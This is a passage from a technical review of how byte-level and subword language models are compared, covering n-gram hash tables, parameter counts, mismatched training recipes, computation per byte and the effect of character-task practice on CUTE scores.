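In some newer designs, the byte model has the large tables, which hold the hash embeddings mentioned earlier. At every byte, the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) of Pagnoni and colleagues takes the six n-grams (runs of n neighbouring bytes) that end there, with lengths from three to eight. A hash function, which is a fixed formula, turns each n-gram into a row number in a table with 500,000 rows. The model adds these six rows to the vector for the byte itself. There are far more possible n-grams than rows, so unrelated n-grams sometimes share one.

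In the largest BLT model, each row of the hash n-gram embedding tables holds 1,280 numbers, so six tables of 500,000 rows contain 3.84 billion weights, compared with 6.4 billion in the Transformer that runs on patches. The sizes in the models' names exclude these tables. Minixhofer and colleagues counted every weight and found 4.53 billion in BLT 1B and 10.55 billion in BLT 7B. On the same count, the subword models they used for comparison, OLMo 2 1B and Olmo 3 7B, have 1.48 billion and 7.30 billion.

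Matching training FLOPs does not correct for differences in the size of lookup tables. Pagnoni and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, count a lookup as zero FLOPs, so a model can gain billions of weights in these tables without any change in its measured compute or advertised size.

Adding six of these tables, each with 400,000 rows, to a 1-billion-parameter BLT trained on 100 billion bytes lowered its loss from 0.850 to 0.826 bits per byte on text like the training data, and from 0.892 to 0.831 on Wikipedia. Pagnoni and colleagues conclude that the tables are vital for matching subword models.

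The hashed tables probably help by giving the byte model something close to subwords. At the final "y" of "strawberry", the five-byte table supplies a learned vector for "berry", which is also a token in GPT-4's tokenizer. Pagnoni and colleagues also tried tables restricted to the most frequent strings of each length, which are even more like a subword vocabulary. With 200,000 rows per length, the loss on text like the training data was 0.830 whether half the rows were for frequent strings or all of them were hashed. This suggests that the hashed tables already store much the same information.

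At each byte, Bolmo adds the vector of the longest token from the original subword vocabulary that ends there. Minixhofer and colleagues say that a larger encoder can generally achieve the same performance without these vectors, but with more computation. BLT's results are consistent with this. With one encoder layer, its hashed tables reduced the loss from 0.850 to 0.822, whereas with five layers the loss was 0.843 without them and 0.844 with them. The tables seem to do some of the encoder's work of combining letters into familiar strings.

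These n-gram tables therefore confound comparisons of prediction loss, but it is less clear how much they matter for character tasks. The vector for "berry" can store the fact that the string has two r's, just as a subword model's vector can, but the byte model also receives the letters one by one. ByT5 did very well on spelling-sensitive tasks without n-gram tables, so a byte model doesn't need them for that. They could still raise its score on a test like CUTE by improving its general grasp of language, including its understanding of the instructions.

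Experimenters can check this by removing the tables from the byte model or by adding similar ones to the subword model. Wang and colleagues did both for prediction loss, with 131,072 rows in total for each kind of model. Their fitted formulas imply that at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, hashing alone lowers the best byte model's loss from 1.147 to 1.131 BPB but does not change the best subword model's loss of 1.070. We would expect this if the tables mainly supply information that subword models already have. Gigant and colleagues found only a small benefit from extra n-gram vectors in a flat byte model.

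Subword models may gain more from other versions of the idea. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) describes training 1.7-billion-parameter subword models with a hashed n-gram memory, and reports much better benchmark scores and BPB with the memory active than with it switched off in the same models. A model that has learned to rely on a component will do badly without it, so this comparison probably overstates the benefit over a model that never had the memory. The paper does show that n-gram tables can be used in subword models, so a fair subword baseline could include them.

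### Which counts to report

Which model is larger can even depend on which parameter count is used. The table gives parameter counts in millions for four pairs of models. The totals for Wang and colleagues' models were calculated from the published layer widths and table sizes. The figures for CANINE, a character-level model that its developers compared with the subword model mBERT, come from Sun and colleagues. The last pair is the 350-million-parameter pair that Maliyawala and Lisal trained on the same text.

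| Subword model / byte or character model | All weights | Without vocabulary and n-gram tables |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT / CANINE | 178 / 132 | 86 / 107 |
| mT5-Small / ByT5-Small | 300 / 300 | 44 / 298.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, 1B | 1,197 / 1,257 | 1,021 / 1,022 |
| Maliyawala and Lisal, 350M | 336 / 351 | 327 / 351 |

Wang and colleagues use another count, which includes the output layer but leaves out the input and n-gram tables. This gives 1,109 million for the subword model and 1,022 million for the byte model, so the byte model appears smaller although it has more weights in total. Leaving out the tables can also mislead. In Maliyawala and Lisal's pair, the main stacks have exactly the same number of weights, 327.4 million, and the byte model's extra weights are in the small networks that turn bytes into patches and back. Those networks perform some of the functions that vocabulary tables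 perform in a subword model.

No single count is right for every purpose. The total determines how much memory a model needs, while the backbone says more about its capacity to process a sentence. A paper should report at least:

- all weights, including every table;
- backbone weights, separating those that run on every byte from those that run once per token or patch;
- weights in the input tables, with n-gram tables listed separately;
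- weights in the output layer.

FLOPs per byte should accompany these counts, because parameter counts alone don't show how often the model uses each parameter. Stating which model a reported size describes also helps. Edman and Fraser describe their two scales as roughly 100 million and 400 million parameters "with a byte-level vocabulary", but their subword model uses the vocabulary of OLMo 2. At the smaller scale, where embedding vectors have 768 numbers, every 10,000 vocabulary entries add 7.7 million weights to an embedding table. The subword model is therefore larger than the stated size, so a lower total weight count can't explain its low CUTE scores.

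### Recipes tuned for one side

Even if a paper reports all the parameter counts, one model may have had a better training recipe. Researchers who spend months improving a byte model may give its subword baseline much less attention, or adapt a baseline from earlier work without noticing that something has broken.

Maliyawala and Lisal documented such a case in November 2026. Before their 350-million-parameter experiment, they ran a pilot with 120-million-parameter models trained on 2.5 billion bytes. The byte model scored 1.213 bits per byte and the subword model scored 1.225 (lower is better). The byte model also scored better on ordinary text, code and mathematics separately. They later judged the subword model defective and trained a repaired one, which scored 1.072.

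The old baseline differed from the later recipe in three ways:

- **Packing.** The program cut the text into windows of 2,048 bytes and tokenized each one separately, producing about 650 tokens per window. The repaired baseline used sequences of exactly 512 tokens, cut from a continuous stream.
- **Initialization.** Each layer of a Transformer adds its output to a running sum. The later recipe starts the weights that write into this sum at smaller values, so that the sum doesn't grow too large in a deep network. The old subword model lacked this scaling.
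- **Learning-rate schedule.** The old schedule depended on the number of training steps instead of the number of bytes read. Models that read different amounts of text per step could then be at different learning rates at the same point in the data.

The repair improved the baseline by 0.153 BPB, about twelve times the byte model's original lead. Maliyawala and Lisal don't isolate the effect of each change, so the main cause of the improvement is unknown, and they exclude the pilot from their conclusions. The pilot had looked sound, and they had trained it with two random seeds, which is more than many studies use. Repeating a run with another seed shows how much the result varies by chance, but it can't reveal a fault present in every run.

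One known mismatch remained in the 350-million-parameter pair, in which the subword model predicted text better than the byte model. The subword model's embedding vectors started with random values with a standard deviation of 0.02, while the byte model's used the software's default of 1. Maliyawala and Lisal say this mismatch could account for part of the gap in prediction, but they did not test it.

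It is unclear which model the difference in starting weights favored. The optimizer, AdamW, changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of the weight's size. At the peak rate of 0.0003, a weight of 0.02 could change by its own size in about 70 steps, while a weight of 1 would need more than 3,000. The larger starting weights would therefore slow the byte vectors' early learning, although the run lasted about 150,000 steps. They may also have helped, because the byte model adds a position signal with values between −1 and 1 to its byte vectors, and vectors that started at 0.02 would be hard to detect beside it.

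It is better to try several starting scales for each model and use the best one for each than to copy the byte model's scale to the subword model. The subword model uses the same embedding table for input and output, so the byte model's starting scale of 1 would produce extreme next-token scores before any training.

A learning rate chosen for one model may not suit the other, so a comparison is more convincing when the rate has been tuned for both. Pagnoni and colleagues searched between 0.0001 and 0.001 at two model sizes and found that 0.0004 was best for both BLT and the subword model, which supports using the same rate for both.

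Comparisons of batch size also depend on the unit. In fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, Xue and colleagues gave ByT5 and mT5 the same number of units per batch, so a ByT5 batch held fewer examples. ByT5-Large needed 2.6 times as many steps as mT5-Large to reach its best score on question answering and 4.5 times as many on summarization. On transliteration, mT5-Large needed 2.5 times as many steps as ByT5-Large. Xue and colleagues reduced the effect of these differences by choosing the best checkpoint for each model. A short fixed number of steps would have favored mT5-Large on question answering and summarization, and ByT5-Large on transliteration.

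Too little fine-tuning can also lower a subword model's score. CANINE's developers reported that it beat mBERT on a multilingual question-answering benchmark. When Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison and fine-tuned mBERT for more epochs, mBERT scored higher than CANINE. They suggest that the earlier mBERT baseline had not been trained for long enough.

Some settings reasonably differ between the models because bytes are shorter than subword tokens. Wang and colleagues' models contain short convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions, spanning 16 positions in the byte model and 4 in the subword model. At 4.56 bytes per token, 4 tokens are about 18 bytes, so the convolutions cover nearly the same length of text in both models.

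Changes to the training objective need more care, because they can alter several things at once. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) describes converting a subword model to bytes or to another subword vocabulary by training it to imitate the original. The byte recipe uses a higher learning rate and an extra loss that pushes the model's internal vectors towards the original's. That loss consistently helped the byte models but had mixed effects on the subword models, so leaving it out of the subword recipe is defensible. If it had helped both, using it only for bytes would have biased the comparison.

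Token superposition, described earlier, causes a more serious problem in Wang and colleagues' CUTE comparison because only the byte models use it. Without it, the subword model would process slightly more text per update than the byte model, about 1.2 million bytes compared with 1.05 million. Superposition multiplies the byte models' text by 1.9, so they process about 1.7 times as much as subword models of equal size.

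## Sequence length, depth and computation per character

Even with identical layers and the same training recipe, a flat byte-level model does more computation per word than a subword model. If a tokenizer splits a ten-letter word into two tokens, a 12-layer subword model applies a layer 24 times to process the word, while a 12-layer byte-level model does so 120 times. The byte-level model also has ten vectors for the word at every layer, while the subword model has two.

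The extra vectors matter because they give attention more positions to select from. At each position, the model computes a query, compares it with a key at every earlier position, and takes in information from the positions that match best. A query can pick out the third letter of a word, or every "r" in it, if each letter has its own position. If "berry" is a single token, a query can pick out only the whole token, and the layers must then extract its letters from one vector. Longer sequences therefore add both computation and positions to select from, and it is hard to add one without the other.

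### Two measures of work per byte

Layers per byte is the number of times a model applies a layer to a position in a text, divided by the number of bytes in the text. For a flat byte model, this is the number of layers. For a subword model with L layers and s bytes per token, it is L / s. For a hierarchical model with K layers that run on every byte and L layers that run once per patch of p bytes, it is K + L / p.

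FLOPs per byte is the computation for one unit divided by the number of bytes the unit covers, or M / s in the notation of the budget identity. The two 400-million-parameter models of Wang and colleagues are convenient for working out both measures because they have the same number of layers and the same width. The FLOPs in the table follow from the formulas in their paper and cover the forward and backward passes of training. Running the trained model takes about a third as many.

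| | Flat byte model | Subword model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 20 | 20 |
| Numbers per vector | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Bytes per position | 1 | 4.56 |
| Layers per byte | 20 | 4.4 |
| Training FLOPs per position | 2.90 billion | 2.80 billion |
| Training FLOPs per byte | 2.90 billion | 0.61 billion |
| CUTE score | 99.2% | 70.8% |

The byte model does 4.7 times as much computation per byte as the subword model. Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues (2026), in *Scratchpad Patching*, report a similar ratio of 4.1 between a flat byte model and a subword model, both with about 2 billion parameters. Their hierarchical model with four-byte patches used a third of the flat model's computation, a smaller reduction than the subword model's, because its small networks still run on every byte.

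A model can apply fewer layers per byte than another and still do more computation per byte. Wang and colleagues' largest subword model has 40 layers and 3 billion parameters, which gives 8.8 layers and about 4.5 billion training FLOPs per byte. Their smallest byte model has 16 layers per byte but uses only about 1.7 billion FLOPs per byte. The subword model scored much lower on CUTE (see the previous section) despite doing more than two and a half times as much arithmetic per byte, so a shortage of arithmetic can't explain its lower score. But it applies fewer layers per byte and has fewer positions, and either of these could explain the score instead of a lack of access to the letters.

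Theoretical work treats these kinds of computation separately. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) consider two ways to give a Transformer more computation without more parameters: padding, which widens the computation by adding blank tokens to the input, and looping, which deepens it by repeating a block of layers. They prove that a Transformer of fixed depth with enough padding can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, a class of highly parallel problems that includes counting. If the number of loops also grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the model can solve problems that most theorists believe lie outside TC⁰. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) adds that extra positions cannot substitute for depth.

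Like padding, bytes add positions without adding depth, but each position also holds a letter. The theorems concern idealized models and amounts of padding that grow much faster than a constant factor, so they don't show how much four or five times as many positions would help. They are still a reason to be careful when comparing models at equal FLOPs, because running the layers four times and processing four times as many positions take about the same computation but don't let a model do the same things.

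### Reading letters and writing letters

The amount of computation depends on the length of the answer as well as the question, because a model runs all its layers for each token or byte it writes. When a subword model spells "there" as "t h e r e", it reads the word as one token but writes about five, typically one for each letter with the space before it. It therefore writes almost letter by letter, much like a byte-level model.

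Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, studied what happens inside subword models when they spell out a token. They gave four models of about 7 billion parameters a few worked examples, then asked them to spell single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 spelled 94.4% of the tokens perfectly, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9%. They then trained small classifiers to identify each letter from the model's internal vectors. In the three models with large vocabularies, the classifiers could identify the first letter from the token's embedding more than 80% of the time, but accuracy fell steadily for later letters. The classifiers were almost always right when they used vectors from the later layers, taken just before the model wrote each letter. In Llama 3, accuracy rose sharply a little before the halfway point of the network.

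So a subword model that can spell a word doesn't necessarily have all its letters available at once. It seems to work out many of them one at a time, with a new pass through the layers for each. This would explain why models that spell well can still fail to name the letter at a given position, a contrast that Hiraoka and Inui take from earlier studies. It also means that a task's answer format affects how much computation a subword model gets. The answer to an insertion task, such as "thebreb", has no spaces and may take only two or three tokens, so the model has few steps to retrieve and edit the spelling.

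*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* tested nearly the opposite case, adding information about a token's letters to its embedding without lengthening the sequence. Counting improved most, by 14.8%, and finding the index of a letter improved by 5.9%. But when asked to reverse a word, the models kept writing it forwards, for example "wheat" instead of "taehw". This fits what the tasks require, since one vector can hold a count of letters, but reversing a word means retrieving its letters one by one in a new order.

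Made-up strings give a subword model both kinds of help. A tokenizer has few long tokens that match random letters, so it has to use short ones, and the model gets more positions to read and more steps in which to write. Wang and colleagues included such strings in their version of CUTE. The byte model scored at least 99% on all of the letter edits below, with words and with random strings, but the 400-million-parameter subword model did very differently on the two:

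| Task | Ordinary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 56.1% | 99.0% |
| Inserting a letter | 19.8% | 80.9% |
| Deleting a letter | 24.7% | 95.2% |
| Replacing a letter | 19.7% | 78.4% |
| Swapping letters | 3.2% | 51.5% |

Both columns use the same weights, so the model had learned how to do these edits but mostly failed to apply them to letters inside longer tokens. Shorter tokens make the letters easier to identify and also add computation, so we can't determine from the table how much each contributed.

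Letting a model write out its reasoning adds output steps but doesn't change how it reads the question. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3.8-27B, a subword model with 64 layers, with a byte-level version of it. They made the byte version by cutting the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 and training the model further, without grouping bytes into patches. The original ran at 22.9 steps per second and the byte version at 24.3, but the original wrote 115 English characters per second and the byte version 24.

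When the models had to answer immediately, the original subword model scored 75.2% on CUTE and the byte version 84.0%. When they could reason first, the scores were 89.4% and 91.2%, so the gap shrank from 8.8 points to 1.8, though the subword model often needed hundreds or thousands of reasoning tokens. The gap remained large on some tasks, such as reversing Chinese strings, where the subword model scored 59% with reasoning and the byte version 93%.

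Without reasoning, the byte version's answers had two to four times as many units as the original's, about what the difference in unit length would produce. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that its lead does not come from writing more. The two versions did write about the same amount of text, but each extra unit is another pass through 64 layers, so the byte version used more computation for the same answer. Part of its lead may also come from extra training on dictionaries of characters and words, which the original did not get.

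### Byte-level input without byte-level depth

With a hierarchical byte model, researchers can keep the letters in the input but remove most of the computation on them. Edman and Fraser did this systematically in September 2026. They trained models of two sizes from scratch on subsets of ClimbMix, the web text collection that Wang and colleagues also used. The smaller models have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and were trained on 1 billion words. The larger ones have 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, and were trained on 4 billion words.

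Besides attention, each Transformer layer has a feed-forward module, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Edman and Fraser let each module run either on every byte or only once per word. In their notation, C stands for character level (in practice, bytes) and W for word level, and the subscripts a and f stand for attention and feed-forward. The flat byte model with 12 layers is (C_a C_f)^12. A model with one byte-level layer, ten word-level layers and one more byte-level layer is (C_a C_f)^1 (W_a W_f)^10 (C_a C_f)^1.

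Word-level layers run only at positions the model selects based on whitespace, so most letters skip them. All the designs begin and end with a full byte-level layer. Their names give the place and number of the word-level layers, so Mid10 has ten in the middle, Bot6 has six near the input and Top6 has six near the output.

After this training, Edman and Fraser fine-tuned each model separately on two datasets, Pure and Diluted, which both include 500 CUTE-style exercises for each of 12 tasks. Pure contains only these exercises, while in Diluted they make up 1% of the data and the rest is ordinary text. Pure is meant to show the best a design can do, and Diluted is closer to how developers normally fine-tune a model. Practice affects the scores a great deal, but all the designs saw the same exercises within each dataset.

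The table gives average CUTE scores for the most informative 12-layer designs, along with their training speed relative to the flat byte model. The layers per byte are estimates that assume 6.1 bytes per word, including the space, and 4.56 bytes per token. The first figure is for the Byte Latent Transformer that cut at spaces, and Wang and colleagues measured the second on ClimbMix.

| Design | Attention layers per byte | Feed-forward layers per byte | Pure | Diluted | Training speed |
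|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat byte: (C_a C_f)^12 | 12 | 12 | 94.0 | 31.2 | 1.00 |
| Bot6: (C_a C_f)^1 (W_a W_f)^6 (C_a C_f)^5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 78.5 | 23.0 | 1.48 |
| Top6: (C_a C_f)^5 (W_a W_f)^6 (C_a C_f)^1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 1.48 |
| Mid8: (C_a C_f)^2 (W_a W_f)^8 (C_a C_f)^2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 27.1 | 14.0 | 1.76 |
| Mid10: (C_a C_f)^1 (W_a W_f)^10 (C_a C_f)^1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.17 |
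| Mid10 CW: Mid10 with byte-level attention in every layer | 12 | 3.6 | 64.0 | 23.9 | 1.31 |
| Mid10 WC: Mid10 with byte-level feed-forward modules in every layer | 3.6 | 12 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 1.43 |
| Subword | 2.6 | 2.6 | 35.5 | 23.1 | 2.21 |

Mid10 receives the same bytes as the flat model but scored zero on Pure, so receiving the letters is not enough to do well on these tasks. Mid10 averages 3.6 layers per byte, but most letters get less computation than that. A letter in the middle of a word passes through only two layers, while a position at the end of a word passes through all 12.

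Zheng and colleagues describe a closely related problem they call patch lag. In a typical hierarchical model, the large Transformer can't process a patch until the patch is complete, so until then the model predicts each byte from what it computed for the previous patch. In a task like writing "thebreb", the layers with most of the model's capacity therefore contribute nothing new until the word is finished. A subword model with 12 layers runs all of them before each token it writes, which may be one reason it did better than Mid10 despite having fewer layers per byte.

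In the two variants of Mid10, restoring byte-level attention in the ten middle layers raised the Pure score from 0.0 to 64.0, while restoring byte-level feed-forward modules raised it only to 1.4. The attention variant took about 9% longer to train, which is far too little to explain a difference of 63 points, so the kind of computation matters more here than the amount.

This makes sense because, to swap two letters, a model has to move information about one letter to the position where it will write the other, and only attention can move information between positions. More feed-forward computation on the vector for "t" doesn't add information about where the "r" is.

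Mid10's zero scores probably reflect, in part, a failure to learn the exercises from 500 examples each. Two of the 12 tasks ask whether a text contains a given letter or word, and always giving the same answer would be right about half the time. Mid10 scored zero on both, so it had not learned to give a valid answer at all. It also scored zero on spelling, where the answer has a space after each letter. If the whitespace rule applies to those spaces, the word-level layers would run for almost every letter of the answer.

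Mid8's low average of 27.1 comes largely from the tasks on words. On Pure, it scored 76.1% at inserting letters, 68.7% at deleting them and 71.5% at replacing them, but only 0.0%, 3.0% and 1.9% at the same tasks on words. Edman and Fraser write that separating the two kinds of task made no meaningful difference to the trends, but this looks like an exception. On the four tasks of inserting, deleting, replacing and swapping letters, Mid8 averaged 63%, compared with 54% for the variant of Mid10 with byte-level attention.

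The conclusion about attention still holds after this check. On the same four tasks, the unmodified Mid10 still scored zero and the variant with byte-level feed-forward modules scored under 3%. But the overall CUTE average is a poor measure of how well these models handle letters. Edman and Fraser don't break down the subword model's 35.5, so a good part of it may come from word-level tasks.

The number of byte-level layers doesn't determine the score either. Bot6 and Top6 have the same number of each kind of layer and run at the same speed, yet Bot6 scored 62 points higher on Pure. Edman and Fraser suggest that later layers do more task-specific processing, so byte-level layers are more useful there. But on Diluted, Top6 scored slightly higher than Bot6.

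The paper also concludes that scores fall as the number of word-level layers replacing byte-level ones in the middle of the network rises from six to eight to ten. This is less certain, because the paper's summary and its task-by-task results disagree about the design with six word-level layers. The summary gives its score on Pure as 37.8, but its individual task scores average 10.2, which would put it below Mid8.

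At 24 layers, the differences on Pure were much smaller. The flat byte model scored 97.5, and four designs with only six byte-level layers scored between 91.4 and 92.0, compared with between 10.2 and 78.5 for the 12-layer designs with six byte-level layers. A few byte-level layers can therefore be enough if the model is larger and is trained on more text and on concentrated exercises. On Diluted, the flat model scored 55.8 and the same four designs scored between 17.8 and 44.3, so more byte-level layers were still an advantage when exercises were rare.

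### What the speeds and parameters show

The flat byte and subword models in this experiment read the same words and have the same number of layers and the same width, but they do very different amounts of computation. At 12 layers, the subword model trained 2.21 times as fast as the flat byte model and generated text 2.81 times as fast. At 24 layers, the ratios were 3.21 and 3.62. Speed depends on hardware and software as well as FLOPs, but the byte model clearly did more computation.

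The subword model, however, has more parameters because of its vocabulary tables. With about 100,000 entries, roughly the size of OLMo 2's vocabulary, each table would add 77 million parameters at the smaller scale, where the whole flat byte model has about 100 million.

Comparing models across the two scales comes much closer to equal computation per byte. The 24-layer subword model applies roughly 400 million weights once per token, or about 88 million per byte, and its output layer adds perhaps another 22 million per byte. The 12-layer flat byte model applies roughly 100 million weights to every byte. The subword model was also trained on four times as much text.

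| | Pure | Diluted |
|---|---|---|
| Flat byte, 12 layers, 1 billion words | 94.0 | 31.2 |
| Subword, 24 layers, 4 billion words | 46.4 | 33.1 |

On Pure, the byte model scored twice as high without doing noticeably more computation per byte. This is good evidence that the subword model's difficulty with concentrated exercises isn't due to a lack of computation. On Diluted, the byte model had no advantage over the larger subword model, so its lead over the 12-layer subword model could be due to computation. Diluted also tests how well a model retains its general ability and learns from rare examples, and the larger model's extra text may have helped it there. This comparison still doesn't separate the effect of seeing letters from the effect of having more positions, because the byte model has four or five positions for every one in the subword model.

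### Removing computation and adding it back

If the byte model depends on its extra positions, removing them should worsen its performance. Wang and colleagues tested this on their trained 1-billion-parameter byte model without retraining it. They divided each prompt into pieces of about four bytes, averaged the vectors within each piece, and ran some of the middle or later layers on this shorter sequence. They then added the results back to the vectors for individual bytes.

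Compressing the prompt in layers 21 to 27 of 28 left performance close to normal on all the tasks tested, including CUTE, and reduced the layers per byte of the prompt from 28 to about 23. Compressing it in earlier layers hurt performance more, and compression harmed the subword model almost everywhere. The byte model apparently needs separate positions for the letters of the question in the first 20 layers but not after that. The test does not show whether the same is true of the answer, because every byte the model wrote kept its own position in every layer.

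Zheng and colleagues gave a hierarchical model more computation without changing its patches. Their method runs the large Transformer on unfinished patches at points where the next byte is hard to predict, and discards these results once the patch is complete. With 16-byte patches, this raised the average score on eight general benchmarks from 48.0% to 54.2%, about the same as the flat byte model's 54.1%. Much of the accuracy that large patches lose on ordinary language tasks therefore comes from reduced computation, but these benchmarks are a poor measure of spelling ability.

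Wang and colleagues' looped model does the equivalent for subwords. It processes the tokens with its full stack of layers, feeds the resulting vectors back into the first layer, and predicts the next token after four passes. All four passes use the same weights, so the parameter count doesn't change. For the 400-million-parameter model, looping raises the layers per byte from 4.4 to 17.5 and the training FLOPs per byte from 0.61 billion to 2.21 billion. The byte model has 20 layers per byte and uses 2.90 billion training FLOPs per byte.

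The looped models closed most of the gap to the byte models in bits per byte, and outscored them on question answering at every size tested. They were trained without token superposition, and therefore on less text. This is strong evidence that the byte models' better loss at equal parameters comes mostly from the additional computation, and that a subword model can use it equally well.

Wang and colleagues plot CUTE results for all their model families, but their text and tables omit the decisive number for character tasks, which is the looped subword models' score. A score near the byte model's 99% would mean that a subword model can recover and edit the letters if it has enough passes, while one near the ordinary subword model's 71% would mean that depth doesn't make up for missing letters or positions.

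The spelling experiments give some reason to expect a result in between. Hiraoka and Inui found with classifiers that letters become readable in the later layers, so more passes could help a model retrieve them. But the looped model still has only one position for "berry", and Edman and Fraser's results suggest that editing tasks depend most on attention between individual letters. A low score also wouldn't show whether the model was missing the letters or just the positions. Adding three or four blank tokens after each real one would test this by giving the subword model about as many positions as the byte model without showing it any letters.

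## Practice on character tasks during training

Ordinary text gives a language model hardly any practice at character tasks, but a small set of exercises can quickly raise the scores of both byte-level and subword models. The clearest measurement of this confound comes from Bolmo, the byteified model mentioned earlier. Further training that included some such exercises raised a subword model's CUTE score by 16 points, and converting the model to bytes added about 6 more.

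### How Olmo 3 became Bolmo

To build Bolmo, Minixhofer and colleagues started from Olmo 3 7B, an open subword model that had already finished its main training. They kept its large Transformer and replaced the parts that turn text into vectors and back. A one-layer encoder processes the bytes, a boundary predictor groups them into patches, and a four-layer decoder produces the output bytes. The boundary predictor can use the next byte because where a tokenizer splits text also depends on what follows. For example, "Wor" may be a token in "Wor!" but not in "World!".

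Training had two stages. In the first, which used 9.8 billion tokens of text, Minixhofer and colleagues froze the Transformer and trained the new parts to imitate the old ones:

- The boundary predictor learned to cut where the tokenizer cuts, with over 99% accuracy.
- The encoder learned to produce patch vectors that had the same effect on the Transformer's first four layers as the original token embeddings.
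- The decoder learned to give each patch the probability that Olmo 3 gave the corresponding token.

In the second stage, they trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens.

Bolmo's training text came from Olmo 3's pretraining collection. Minixhofer and colleagues added 75 million tokens of CUTE-style exercises to about 172 billion tokens of this text. The exercises, which made up about 0.04% of the mix, involved tasks such as spelling words out, reversing them, and swapping, deleting or replacing their letters. Training used less than a third of the mix, so it included only about 21 million tokens of exercises, as Edman and Fraser point out.

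The exercises used 150,000 English words, none of which appear in CUTE's test questions, so Bolmo couldn't have memorized the answers. But excluding the test words doesn't remove the advantage of practice, because a model can learn from other words what the instructions mean, what a valid answer looks like and how to carry out the edits.

### How much of the gain came from practice

In its main results, *Bolmo* compares the new model with the original Olmo 3 and reports a gain of 21.7 points on CUTE. An appendix adds a control in which Olmo 3 kept its subword tokenizer and continued training on 39.3 billion tokens of the same data mix, including the character exercises.

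| | CUTE | EXECUTE |
|---|---|---|
| Original Olmo 3 | 56.9 | 55.1 |
| Olmo 3 with continued training | 72.9 | 69.2 |
| Bolmo | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| Gain from continued training | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| Bolmo's lead over the control | 5.7 | 2.4 |

About three quarters of the apparent gain on CUTE, and 85% of the gain on EXECUTE, therefore appeared without any change of input unit.

Strictly speaking, the 16 points are the effect of all the continued training, most of which was on ordinary text. But the same training lowered Olmo 3's average in mathematics from 55.3 to 49.8 and in code from 39.5 to 37.8, so it didn't improve the model in general. Minixhofer and colleagues credit the exercises for the improvement on character tasks, which seems right. Bolmo's mathematics average also fell, to 48.9, but the control's fell almost as far, so little of that drop can be attributed to using bytes.

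The model improved on EXECUTE even though the exercises were all in English and can't have taught it how Korean or Amharic words are spelled. Much of what it learned was therefore probably how to do the tasks with knowledge it already had. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that the exercises also taught some general knowledge about the characters within words. Skill and knowledge don't always improve together, since Zhang and colleagues report that their 27-billion-parameter byteified model gained skill at character operations but lost some of its knowledge about characters.

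The smaller version of Bolmo, made from OLMo 2 1B, scored 60.0 on CUTE, up from 27.5 for the original. Minixhofer and colleagues don't report a continued-training control for it, so the gain of 32.5 points can't be divided between practice and bytes. After the first stage of training, when the model already received bytes but its Transformer was unchanged, it scored 28.8, barely above the original. This shows that supplying the letters is not enough by itself, but it isn't a fair test of what bytes can offer, because the first stage trains the model to imitate its subword original.

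Other models besides Olmo have also improved greatly with practice. *StringLLM* (2024) describes fine-tuning three subword models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on string-processing tasks. This raised their average accuracy by 39 to 57 points and changed their average on general benchmarks by less than 1.5 points. However, the accuracy scores come from prompts that asked the models to write programs. A program can process letters that the model itself can't identify, so the gains don't show that the models learned to spell.

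### What the continued-training control can isolate

The control starts from the same weights as Bolmo, uses the same data, optimizer and batch size, and gives the large Transformer the same number of updates. This removes most of the difference in practice on character tasks, but the remaining 5.7 points are the effect of the whole conversion, not just of access to letters.

Some of the other changes favor Bolmo. It has 330 million more parameters than Olmo 3, even though the conversion removed an output table of about 410 million, so the new parts must contain over 700 million. Nearly all of these are used on every byte. Olmo 3's Transformer layers have about 6.5 billion parameters but run only once per 4.4 bytes, which works out to about 1.5 billion per byte. By this rough count, Bolmo does about 40% more computation per byte than the control.

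Bolmo also had slightly more practice than the control, about 21 million tokens of exercises compared with 17 million, because the control skipped the first stage of training. Bolmo's large Transformer was frozen during that stage, but its new encoder and decoder could learn from the exercises.

Other features put Bolmo at a disadvantage on character tasks. Its Transformer had already been trained on almost 6 trillion subword tokens, and the conversion to bytes preserves the subword setup as far as possible, using patches that match the old tokens and a table of the old embeddings. As the previous section showed, models that do most of their computation on word-sized units are worse at editing letters than flat byte models. The 5.7 points could easily understate the gain from training a flat byte model from scratch.

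Minixhofer and colleagues also give no score for a Bolmo trained without the exercises, though they write that byte-level models did not acquire this knowledge without them in such a short training run. If that score were about 57, the same as the original Olmo 3's, then switching to bytes alone would add nothing, the exercises alone would add 16 points, and both together would add 21.7. The last 5.7 points would depend on having both, so crediting them to bytes alone would be misleading.

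### Earlier byte models and the role of scale

Minixhofer and colleagues tested earlier byte-level models of similar size, and none beat the original Olmo 3. Neither those models nor the original Olmo 3 had been trained on the added exercises.

| | CUTE | EXECUTE |
|---|---|---|
| EvaByte 6.5B | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| BLT 7B | 52.3 | 46.3 |
| TFree-Hat 7B | 54.2 | 41.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B (subword) | 56.9 | 55.1 |

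This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the input unit largely determines how well a model handles letters. Minixhofer and colleagues propose that models acquire character understanding mainly through scale, meaning more parameters and more training text, but that byte-level models acquire it sooner. If so, Olmo 3 could have made up for its subword tokens by training on more text, although not all developers of the byte-level models have published how much text they used.

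The known figures fit this. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, pretraining covered 5.93 trillion tokens, or about 26 trillion bytes. That is nearly six times the 4.5 trillion bytes that Pagnoni and colleagues used for their largest BLT.

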